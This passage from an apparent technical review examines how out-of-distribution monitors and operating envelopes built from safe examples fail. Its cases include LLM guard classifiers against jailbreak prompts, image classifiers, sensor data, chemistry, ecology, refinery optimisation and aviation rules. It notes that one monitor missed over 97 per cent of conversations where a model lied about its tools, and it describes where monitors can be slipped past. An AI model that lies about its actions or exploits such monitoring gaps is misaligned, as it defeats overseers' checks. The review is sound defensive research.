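Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance detector cut the false-exclusion rate from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, while the share of failures caught in the other tests stayed the same. The formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain why so few were enough. Suppose N safe conversations have no spread in some direction, and 20 new ones lie a distance δ away in that direction. Adding them raises the variance there from zero to about 20δ²/N. Their squared Mahalanobis distance in that direction, which had no limit before the addition, becomes δ² divided by this variance, or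 about N/20, however large δ is.

However, the ellipsoid stretches equally in both directions and covers everything between the two groups, so it may now include inputs that nobody has checked, as in the example with two clusters of aircraft states. It will also accept more unsafe conversations in Swahili. The guard model would then have to catch them, but its training set contained almost no Swahili. Feng and colleagues did not test unsafe Swahili conversations, so the repair's effect on false inclusions in that language is unknown.

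Even 7.6 per cent is more than seven times the intended rate. The repair also depended on knowing that the rejected conversations were safe. In this experiment they were translations of conversations already labelled safe, but in deployment someone who reads Swahili would have had to check them.

### Turning rejections into training data

Feng and colleagues added safe inputs to widen the region the monitor accepts. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used rejected inputs for the opposite purpose, to train a monitor on new attacks. They developed the method with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant based on a language model.

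The monitor is a small classifier built on GPT-2 and trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The accepted region therefore includes prompts that resemble either kind of training prompt, and the classifier then classifies these as safe or unsafe. Training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The method relies on large numbers of negative examples at every stage before deployment.

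In the first test, Yang and colleagues turned 1,050 unsafe prompts into attacks of ten types and mixed them with 954 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. The monitor flagged 95.5 per cent of the attacks as unfamiliar, and 96.8 per cent of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, not in held-out data, which probably explains why this rate is above 1 per cent. They do not report how many of the 33 were safe.

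The test again compares different styles of text. The ordinary training prompts are all shorter than 100 characters, and many of the attacks put a short request inside unusual or much longer text, so format or length alone could probably identify a large share of the attacks.

After deployment, each flagged prompt triggers a small update that trains the classifier to label such prompts unsafe. Yang and colleagues simulated this one attack type at a time, using 992 attacks that the monitor had flagged and keeping 50 of each type for testing. The classifier took a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new type, and 38 for the slowest type. A single classifier updated on all ten types in turn caught every test attack. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85 per cent when the updates changed only a small set of added parameters,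 but fell to 80 per cent when they changed the whole network.

These updates worked so well partly because every prompt used for them was an attack. A deployed monitor would also flag harmless prompts in an unfamiliar style or language. If attacks made up 1 per cent of traffic, and the monitor flagged 95.5 per cent of them and 3.5 per cent of safe prompts, nearly four in five flagged prompts would be safe. Giving all flagged prompts the same label would teach the classifier either to block harmless users or to let attacks through. Yang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in the attacks' formats, so their classifier may have learned to block the formats themselves.

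A person could label the flagged prompts before each update. At the rates above, they would have to review about 44 of every thousand prompts, a heavy load for a busy service. They would also miss any errors that the monitor doesn't flag. In the MOOD tests, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance let through more than 97 per cent of the conversations in which the model lied about its tools. Unless operators also check a sample of the accepted conversations, the people choosing new training data would never see those failures.

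## Experiments with image and sensor classifiers under changed conditions

Tests on images can change one thing at a time, whereas tests on text usually change the source of a prompt together with its harmfulness. Researchers can blur a photograph of a dog, which changes its appearance but not the correct label (a *covariate shift*), or show the classifier a sharp photograph of an animal it has no label for (a *semantic shift*). When the classifier does have a label for the object, researchers know which label is correct, so they can check the classifier's predictions both inside and outside the envelope.

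### Changed appearance or a new kind of object

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can still recognise new kinds of object when conditions change. They used classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. For each classifier, they used five other image collections as the new objects. They applied 15 corruptions at the highest severity, including noise, blur and weather effects, to both known and new objects. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve.

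| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.759 | 0.378 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 | 0.700 | 0.592 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.616 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.777 |

On corrupted ImageNet, both distances scored well below 0.5, so known objects usually looked less familiar than new ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the corruption changing the geometry of the representation, which makes distances to clean training images misleading. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100, perhaps because that classifier had been trained on artificially altered images.

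The DART method keeps two running averages of the network's representation, one for inputs it has provisionally labelled known and one for those it has labelled new. It scores each input by its relative distance to the two averages and splits the batch where the scores separate best. It then updates both averages so that they follow changes in the weather or camera.

DART works well partly because it learns from unlabelled deployment inputs, as PQ learners do. In most of the tests, half the images in each batch showed new objects. Since the method divides every batch in two, a batch with no new objects could mislead it. Lee and colleagues report that it stays reliable when only 1 per cent of inputs are new, provided its averages have settled first. When they mixed all five collections of new objects in one stream, the area under the curve fell to 0.681.

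A deployed model may also receive a mix of changed images of known objects and clean images of new ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests this harder case with ImageNet. Earlier detectors scored between 0.498 and 0.690, while a new method that examines an object's parts and how they fit together scored 0.796. The full version of the new method is too slow for a moving vehicle, processing only about one image per second compared with 89 for a simple baseline.

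### Why older tests missed the problem

Older benchmarks usually left changed images of known objects out of the test or counted them as unfamiliar. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted them as familiar. In one test, the classifier was trained on handwritten digits, and the detector also had to accept digits from postal envelopes and house numbers while rejecting letters and pictures of clothing. Once the test included these other digits, the area under the curve fell from 0.961 to 0.361 for a detector based on the classifier's confidence, and from 0.959 to 0.698 for one based on Mahalanobis distance.

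The original test did not require a detector to recognise digits. A score based only on the average brightness and contrast of features in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style, reached 0.998. The older detectors could therefore have scored well by detecting differences in style between the collections of digits, letters and clothing.

Yang and colleagues proposed subtracting this style score from a familiarity score computed at the top of the network:

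S(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ),

where p(x) is the estimated density of the top-layer features and p(xₙ) that of the style features. If content and style are independent, the difference measures the familiarity of the content alone. On the digits test with changed images, this raised the area to 0.885. On the original test, it scored 0.939, below the simple confidence score, because style had been such a useful shortcut there.

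The method also did well on chest X-rays. The classifier was trained to detect COVID-19 on images from one Spanish image bank. In the test, chest X-rays from two other sources counted as familiar, and bone X-rays and CT scans counted as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance had an area of 0.800, but a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the chest X-rays also accepted 99.7 per cent of the unfamiliar scans. Subtracting the style score reduced that share to 8.4 per cent. The method still did poorly on some obviously irrelevant images, with an area of only 0.525 for a collection of everyday objects.

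*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to ImageNet by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the known images in the test. These additions lowered the area under the ROC curve for classifier confidence from 0.760 to 0.608 on new objects that were hard to distinguish from known ones, and most methods lost more than 0.10. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes further by matching the range of appearances across known and new objects, so that style can't separate them.

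The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 54.4 per cent when the test included the changed images, which made up about 50,000 of the 95,000 known images. This implies that the classifier was right on only about 35 per cent of the changed images, so a detector that rejected all of them would have stopped nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider it a mistake to reject these images, since a person would still recognise a blurred dog as a dog.

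A change in appearance is a benign shift only if the classifier still labels the changed images correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes two ways to score a detector. A detector meant to find new classes should accept every changed image of a known object, while one meant to prevent failures should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, make a similar judgement for medical scans. One of their classifiers detects Alzheimer's disease in a particular type of MRI scan. They treat scans from another MRI machine as changed versions of familiar inputs. They treat CT scans of the same patients as unfamiliar inputs, even though the diagnosis is the same, because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT and they expect the classifier to be unreliable there.

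### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish whether an input is inside the training distribution from whether the model is right about it, which gives four combinations. To illustrate the difference, they brighten the test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset, and measure a classifier's accuracy at each brightness level.

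In the table, original images count as inside the envelope and brightened ones as outside. The last column assumes a test with equal numbers of each and a perfect detector, which rejects every brightened image and no original ones.

| Images | Envelope | Model right | Model wrong | Share of all errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | inside | 93.7% | 6.3% | none |
| Brightness × 2 | outside | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76% |
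| Brightness × 3 | outside | 55.2% | 44.8% | 88% |
| Brightness × 4 | outside | 37.9% | 62.1% | 91% |

At double brightness, even a detector that perfectly identified images outside the envelope would miss about a quarter of the classifier's errors, and four in five of the images it rejected would have been classified correctly. No threshold on familiarity alone can fix both problems, because the classifier's errors on the original images fall inside the envelope and many of its correct answers fall outside it.

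Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs in 54 scenarios, pairing two network designs with 27 sets of new objects, changed images or deliberate attacks. Every rejection of a new object was correct, because the model had no right label for it. In most of the new-object scenarios, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar inputs were changed images or attacks.

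The 7 per cent figure depends on how many new objects the test contains, and deployment traffic will often contain far fewer. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 6.3 per cent on familiar images, and new objects make up 1 per cent of traffic. Errors on familiar images are then about 6.2 per cent of traffic, so even a perfect detector of new objects would catch only 14 per cent of all errors.

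Guérin and colleagues also compared six detectors and found that the rankings depended on whether detectors were scored on catching unfamiliar inputs or the model's errors. A method that draws boxes around the training examples was clearly the most cautious when scored on errors, but not when scored on unfamiliar inputs. A team that chooses the detector for its operating envelope using a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for preventing errors.

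### Why distance can miss a new object

Distance also fails to flag some inputs that are clearly new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known objects with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped.

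Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in larger classifiers came from information missing from the network's representation. They trained a linear classifier on the representations of both known and new objects to separate the two. It still made errors on the harder collections, even with a very large network trained on images from across the internet. They call the remaining error irreducible, but this is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

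The rest of the error came largely from measuring distance in the wrong directions. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular collection of new objects improved the performance of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but the best directions for one collection made detection of other collections worse. Safe examples show how much inputs normally vary in each direction, but not which directions will matter for an unknown failure.

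A better statistical fit to the safe examples doesn't necessarily improve failure detection. Li and colleagues took a model that fitted representations of ImageNet images well and gradually replaced its fitted covariances with a fixed, uninformative one. The fit got worse, but detection of new objects steadily improved. Choosing the envelope that best fits held-out safe examples may therefore select one that is worse at detecting failures.

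Some apparent false inclusions are partly due to errors in the test. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examines images that detectors confidently but wrongly accepted. In the ImageNet tests, many of these images contained something close to a known category, such as a striped texture resembling a zebra. In surgical and industrial images, however, most were real errors caused by blur, subtle changes in appearance or similar-looking objects. Cleaner labels would improve the ImageNet scores but would not remove the surgical and industrial errors.

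*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes an alternative that identifies internal features a landing system's predictions rely on and discards a prediction when those features are absent. This could catch a failure to detect the runway in an image that looks normal, but not an error in how later layers use features that are present.

### When rejecting unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile

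Even if familiarity predicts correctness imperfectly, it can be useful when errors have serious consequences. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, which may perform worse even though the objects are familiar. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's results unreliable. Gutbrod and colleagues add that medical teams often lack the data to make a classifier work on every scanner, so flagging unfamiliar scans may be more practical.

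The brightness results show when this argument holds. Suppose a wrong answer is C times as bad as handing an image to a person. Rejecting a group of images is then worthwhile if the share the model gets wrong, multiplied by C, is more than 1. C must be above 5.1 at double brightness and above 2.2 at triple brightness. If C is 10, an operator should reject both groups, even though most of the rejected answers would have been correct.

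If an error were twenty times as bad as a rejection, the same calculation would favour rejecting the original images too, because the model gets 6.3 per cent of them wrong. An envelope can't prevent those errors, because the images are inside it. The calculation also needs an error rate for each group, so someone must first label a sample of the unfamiliar images.

### Monitoring batches of sensor data

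A monitor can also compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data, instead of judging each input separately. SafeML measures how far each feature's cumulative distribution in the batch is from that in the training data, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator with safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles to study how to choose the batch size and threshold for such a monitor.

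Farhad and colleagues chose the batch size by *power analysis*, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. By a standard approximation, comparing two averages at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, requires 16/d² samples per group. A difference of half a standard deviation requires 64 samples, and a quarter requires 256. The largest requirement they found was 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30 per cent and used 120 frames, or four seconds of driving.

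Four seconds is a long delay for some uses, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 56 metres in that time. The batch may also contain less information than the usual power calculation assumes, because that calculation requires independent samples and frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Taking frames further apart would make them more independent but lengthen the delay.

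Distance tended to be larger where the classifier was wrong. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified test inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified inputs. Farhad and colleagues used the distances of the misclassified inputs as their starting threshold, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms. Setting the threshold this way requires known errors, so the method does not rely on positive examples alone.

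In the evaluation, a batch counted as a failure only if the classifier got all 120 frames wrong, and as a success if it got 80 per cent right. Batches with half the frames wrong counted as neither, although a classifier with that error rate would be dangerous in many applications. Even though the two categories were easy to tell apart, the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

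In a second test, on traffic signs, the method completely separated correct from incorrect outputs. The sign classifier was 99.73 per cent accurate and made too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues treated one class of sign as outside its scope. Most of the errors then came from that class. The test shows that distance can reveal a new kind of sign but provides little evidence about mistakes on familiar ones.

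### How a few known failures can help or harm

Most teams already have some negative examples: the inputs that their own model gets wrong. The simplest way to use them is to leave them out of the safe examples, which takes almost no extra work. One classifier in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they removed misclassified training images before fitting the box-based detector, the share of errors it rejected rose slightly, from 75 to 77 per cent on average across the 54 scenarios. The share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68 per cent after rounding.

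Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues found in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) that a classifier trained with only 64 random natural images as negative examples beat the leading anomaly detectors of the time on an ImageNet benchmark. They attribute this to the structure of images, which makes even a few examples of anomalies very informative.

A hypothetical case shows how a few examples of a fault can improve detection. Suppose safe inputs have 100 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain fault raises one of them by 4. An envelope based on distance from the average safe input, set to reject 5 per cent of safe inputs, catches only about 30 per cent of these faults, because ordinary variation in the other 99 measurements hides the change. If engineers have ten examples of the fault, they can average them and score new inputs only by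 their position along the line from the safe average to the fault average. This rule catches about 93 per cent of the faults while still rejecting 5 per cent of safe inputs.

The same rule catches only about 5 per cent of faults in a different measurement, no better than rejecting inputs at random, while the distance envelope still catches 30 per cent. The ten negatives improved detection of one fault by making the rule ignore almost everything else. Ye, Chen and Zheng study this effect in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), and warn that labelled anomalies can bias a detector when they differ from the anomalies it is later used on.

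Image experiments show the same dependence on similarity. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unseen". The classifier recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unseen, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Larger sets of negatives don't remove the problem. *Outlier exposure* trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images. Zhang and colleagues used collections covering hundreds of categories, none of which appeared among the new objects in their tests. The table compares the confidence scores of the resulting classifier and an ordinary one by area under the ROC curve.

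| Known images | New objects | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | hard to distinguish | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | easy to distinguish | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | hard to distinguish | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | easy to distinguish | 0.901 | 0.890 |

Outlier exposure improved detection most where the training negatives closely resembled one of the test collections. It made detection slightly worse in the last row.

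Outlier exposure can make a classifier less reliable under a benign shift. In a test on CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on changed images of known objects by more than 10 per cent. The training had lowered the classifier's confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

Engineers can avoid much of the harm by keeping the distance envelope and adding the negatives as a second check. Christensen and colleagues' procedure for aircraft data is similar in that its negatives can only shrink the accepted region. In the example with 100 measurements, engineers could set each rule to reject 2.5 per cent of safe inputs, then reject any input that fails either rule. The combination would reject at most 5 per cent of safe inputs, catch at least 88 per cent of the known fault, and still catch about 20 per cent of faults in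 other measurements.

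## What chemistry, ecology, process engineering and aviation do in practice

Chemists, ecologists, process engineers and aviation regulators all ask people who fit models to data to state where those models are valid. Most of the distance measures they use are familiar. Their practices differ more in whether they draw the boundary using the model's errors or only the location of the data.

### Chemistry: the applicability domain

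Chemists often predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles for using such models in regulation, one of which requires "a defined domain of applicability". A model's *applicability domain* is the set of molecules for which its predictions are reliable enough for their purpose. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a prediction can replace a laboratory test only if the substance falls inside the model's domain and other conditions are met. The OECD principle doesn't specify how to set the domain's boundaries.

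The simplest domain is a box that spans the range of each measured property in the training molecules. For linear regression, chemists often use *leverage*,

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the new molecule's properties, with an added 1 for the intercept, and X holds the same lists for the n training molecules. If the linear model is right, the part of the prediction's variance that comes from estimating the coefficients is proportional to h. With p coefficients, the average leverage of the training molecules is p/n, and the usual warning limit is three times that. Leverage is Mahalanobis distance in another form, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). With 100 molecules and four properties, the limit is 0.15, which corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of about 3.7. It therefore draws a single ellipsoid and accepts any gap in the middle.

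Another common measure, *Tanimoto similarity*, compares the molecules' structural fragments. It is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number of distinct fragments found in either. If one has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A typical rule accepts a molecule if its nearest training molecule is similar enough.

Chemists can test whether errors grow with distance from the training set, because laboratories have measured many molecules that the models predict badly. In this setting, a "positive example" is a molecule whose prediction was accurate, whether or not the molecule is toxic. In 2004, Robert Sheridan and colleagues at Merck found that similarity to the nearest training molecule was a good guide to a prediction's accuracy. Ruifeng Liu and colleagues later compared a deep neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour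 method on 21 data sets. All three became less accurate as molecules became less similar to the training set. For molecules with almost no similarity to it, all three returned roughly the average activity of the training molecules, and a user who saw only that output would have no reason to doubt it.

Distance from the training data isn't always the best guide to how accurate a prediction will be. In 2008, Igor Tetko and colleagues compared six measures on twelve models of toxicity to a single-celled freshwater organism. Disagreement among an ensemble of models best separated small errors from large ones. This measure depends on the models' predictions as well as on where the training molecules lie.

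Small structural changes can also have large effects, which chemists call *activity cliffs*. Dextromethorphan is a cough medicine, and its mirror image, levomethorphan, is a strong opioid. If a list of fragments ignores three-dimensional arrangement, it is identical for the two drugs, so their Tanimoto similarity is 1 and no threshold can separate them. Conversely, a model based on a known mechanism may stay accurate well beyond the molecules used to fit it. One example is a model of how the toxicity of many simple, unreactive chemicals rises steadily with their solubility in fat.

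### Ecology: the area of applicability

Ecologists fit models to measurements at a limited number of sites and then predict for every point on a map, often including mountains or deserts where nobody has taken a measurement. In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the *area of applicability*, the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error should still hold. (Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and measures its error on the rest.)

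Their method standardises each predictor, such as rainfall or altitude, and multiplies it by its importance in the fitted model. The *dissimilarity index* of a new location is then

DI = d/d̄,

where d is the distance to the nearest training site in these weighted coordinates and d̄ is the average distance between pairs of training sites. A value of 0.5 means that the nearest site is half as far away as two training sites typically are from each other. Weighting by importance addresses the scaling problem in the two-cluster example, since a predictor that hardly affects the model's output hardly affects the distance.

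To set the threshold, the method measures the distance from each training site to the nearest one in a different cross-validation group, or *fold*, and divides it by d̄. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3, any value above 0.6 is an outlier.

In simulations, Meyer and Pebesma found that prediction errors inside the area were comparable to the cross-validation error, and that the cross-validation error did not apply outside it. But the threshold depends heavily on the choice of folds. Suppose training sites lie in tight clusters, with neighbours 0.1 apart and clusters 1 apart in weighted coordinates. If the folds are random, most sites have a neighbour from another fold about 0.1 away. If each cluster is its own fold, that distance is about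 1, so the accepted radius is roughly ten times as large. The cross-validation error then measures prediction for a new cluster and will usually be higher, so an "inside" label can't be interpreted without the error for the same folds.

Ecologists disagree about how to split data for cross-validation. Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that holding out whole areas can greatly overestimate a map's error, and recommended checking the map against a random sample of locations instead. Such a sample would also provide direct evidence about locations outside the training clusters, which cross-validation can't provide however the data are split.

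Another objection is that a single training site is enough to place similar locations inside the area. Fabian Schumacher, Meyer and colleagues responded with the *local point density*, which counts the training sites within the threshold distance of a new location. It distinguishes a prediction backed by fifty similar sites from one backed by a single site, though both are inside the area.

The importance weights can also cause the index to miss unfamiliar conditions. If a predictor barely varied across the training sites, the model cannot have learned its effect, so the index gives it almost no weight. A new location could then have an extreme value of that predictor and still fall inside the region. The same happens with a climbing intruder when the log contains only level ones.

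Ecologists know the prediction error at each held-out site because the true value there has been measured. However, the basic threshold uses only distances, so a cluster of badly predicted sites doesn't shrink the area. Meyer and Pebesma use the errors in a separate step, which relates the dissimilarity index to cross-validation performance. A user can then restrict the map to locations where the expected error is acceptable. This boundary is more useful than the basic threshold, but drawing it requires data on failures as well as successes.

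### Process engineering: keeping an optimiser inside the data

In chemical plants, engineers often use a fitted model to choose the next input as well as to judge inputs from elsewhere. An optimiser searches for the settings with the lowest predicted cost. This search itself causes distribution shift, because the lowest prediction often occurs where the model underestimates the cost.

Suppose an optimiser compares 100 settings that all have a true cost of 50. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 90 settings close to the data and 10 for the ten far from it. The lowest prediction averages about 47.5 among the 90 and about 34.6 among the ten, and the optimiser picks one of the ten distant settings more than 99 per cent of the time.

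Restricting the search to the 90 familiar settings removes most of the problem, but the model still underestimates the chosen setting's cost by about 2.5. A calibrated envelope's guarantee also no longer holds here, because settings selected by an optimiser aren't exchangeable with settings from the log. If the envelope wrongly includes a small area where the model underestimates cost, the optimiser may select a setting from that area.

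Schweidtmann and colleagues note that most earlier work restricted each input separately, which makes the allowed region a box. Real plant data rarely fill a box, so the box either excludes good settings or includes untested combinations. Their method, described earlier, checks the data for holes and separate clusters, then constrains the optimiser to either a convex hull or a one-class region.

They compared the two on eight noisy two-dimensional data sets. For each, they trained a small neural network to reproduce a known function with several peaks and valleys, then searched for the network's lowest prediction. Because the function is known, they could calculate its actual value at each chosen setting, with lower values being better.

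| Data shape | Hull: predicted | Hull: actual | One-class region: predicted | One-class region: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | −5.2 | 3.3 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Two circles | −5.1 | −1.5 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Box | −5.4 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| Box with hole | −6.4 | −4.7 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| Circle with hole | −5.0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Two ovals | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Oval | −4.6 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
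| Second box | −4.2 | −4.1 | −3.8 | −3.8 |

With the hull, the network's predictions were off by more than 1.5 in four cases, and were too optimistic each time. On the banana, it predicted the run's best result at a setting that was actually very bad. The error on the first box is more surprising, since a box has no holes or inward curves. A few noisy points had stretched the hull into an area with little data, and the one-class region excluded that area.

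Schweidtmann and colleagues judge the methods by prediction error, and on that measure the one-class region was much better in five cases and about equal in three. Its advantage is smaller when the methods are compared by the actual values at the settings they chose. On the second box, the hull's prediction was accurate and its setting was better, so the one-class region had excluded a good setting. The hull also led to the better setting on the box with a hole, but only by luck, since the network's prediction there was wrong by 1.65. The one-class region prevented the worst outcomes but gave up a moderate amount of possible improvement, which is usually worthwhile in a plant.

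They then applied the method to a sulphur recovery unit at an Italian refinery, using about 10,000 records. Two networks predicted the concentrations of hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide in the waste gas from five flows at four times each, giving 20 inputs. The data contained several persistent holes and a separate cluster, so they used a one-class region. The optimiser had to choose an air flow that would leave twice as much hydrogen sulphide as sulphur dioxide, the proportion in which the two react.

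The optimiser chose a scaled air flow of 0.266, compared with 0.174 to 0.198 at the three earlier times in the input, and predicted an almost perfect balance. Schweidtmann and colleagues had no physical model of the plant to check this prediction against, and they ran only one control step. The test shows that an optimiser can satisfy such a constraint quickly enough for control, in about a third of a second, but it doesn't show that the chosen air flow would have worked.

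Schweidtmann and colleagues use one-class methods, which fit the boundary without failed cases, because most engineering applications provide only valid training points. They do mention that simulations can fail. Recording where that happens would give engineers some negative examples without extra simulations.

### Aviation: declaring and monitoring a region

Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers start from the aircraft's operation rather than from data, first describing who will use the system and for which tasks. This description includes an *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system is meant to operate, such as weather and location. Developers then refine this domain into an operational design domain for the machine-learning component, which can include sensor properties such as a camera's blur or contrast. The component's range for a parameter is often narrower than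 the system's, for example because the model performs too poorly in heavy rain. Subject-matter experts must check that the parameters are complete and that their ranges and dependencies are correct.

For inputs outside the defined domain, EASA also expects some combination of a monitor that detects them, functions that keep the component working as intended outside its own domain, and functions that keep the aircraft safe outside the system's domain. EASA considers monitoring fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much harder for images and language, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. Developers must record data in service to check that their assumptions about the domain still hold, and must set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance.

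One suggested way to use the model's test errors in this process is to look for areas of the domain where they are high, then change the system's design or restrict its use there. EASA also limits the consequences of failure by initially refusing machine-learning components that contain items at the most critical assurance levels.

EASA's proposed third issue, released in June 2026, extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present. A separate EASA proposal contains detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the intended domain ends, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and what the system should *not* be used for, which a log of successes does not show.

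Kaakai and colleagues classify individual data points by where they lie relative to the operating region. *Nominal* points lie in its interior and *outliers* lie outside it. An *edge case* has exactly one parameter at its limit, while a *corner case* lies where limits meet. A corner case can be infeasible. For example, an aircraft cannot stand still at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high. The model must behave correctly at the edges and at every feasible corner.

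An envelope based on density is poorly suited to this requirement. Suppose the log's 622,110 states are spread evenly over a box with five variables. Only about one state in 100,000 will be near a corner, with every variable in the top or bottom 5 per cent of its range. That leaves about six such states across 32 corners, so the envelope will probably reject most corners, whether they are impossible or just rare. Engineers can use it to choose where to test, but the region they have to defend includes those corners.

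Inliers and novelties, the bad points that look normal, are harder still to detect. In one example, the description of a take-off component omits air temperature. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet in unusually warm air, the component responds as it should at Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect such a case, because engineers who had known to measure temperature would have included it in the description. They suggest checking whether the output is in a plausible range and, for data errors, comparing the input with an independent sensor.

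### What people describe and what a network processes

A more basic objection is that the declared region may have little to do with the inputs on which the network works. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that people describe a domain by roads, weather and lighting, while a network processes arrays of numbers. In their example, an image detector labels street art on a building as a bus. That photograph would fall well inside a region described by weather, road type and time of day. Fog is hard for people but may not be equally hard for the network.

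They warn that adding detail to the human description could create false confidence. They would rather probe the network to find where it actually works, translate the result into terms safety engineers can use, and build monitors around it. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible their approach is. Retraining makes it harder because each new version of the network may work in a different region.

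Fitting an envelope to the network's internal vectors resolves only part of the objection, because the street art will fall inside the envelope if the network represents it like a bus. Finding the region where the network works requires looking at its mistakes.

### Which requirements a safe-only envelope can help meet

Two road-vehicle standards describe what else a safety argument needs. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian against low sun. It classifies scenarios as hazardous or non-hazardous and as known or unknown to engineers, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Positive examples belong only to the known, non-hazardous group, so an envelope treats the other three groups alike, as "unfamiliar". UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a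 structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case must also address what happens when a vehicle leaves its operating region.

| Requirement | What a safe-only envelope can contribute | What engineers need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Detect inputs outside the region | A distance score for each input | Monitors for conditions missing from the input |
| Check that traffic still resembles the original data | A record of how distances change over time | New checks of the model's answers |
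| Set ranges and dependencies | A first draft based on the log | Expert review |
| Behave correctly at edges and corners | A list of thinly covered areas | Tests in those areas |
| Find hazardous conditions | Suggestions for where to look | Hazard analysis and a search for failures |
| Exclude known dangerous uses | Nothing reliable | Written exclusions that override the envelope |
| Respond safely outside the region | A signal to switch | A tested fallback |

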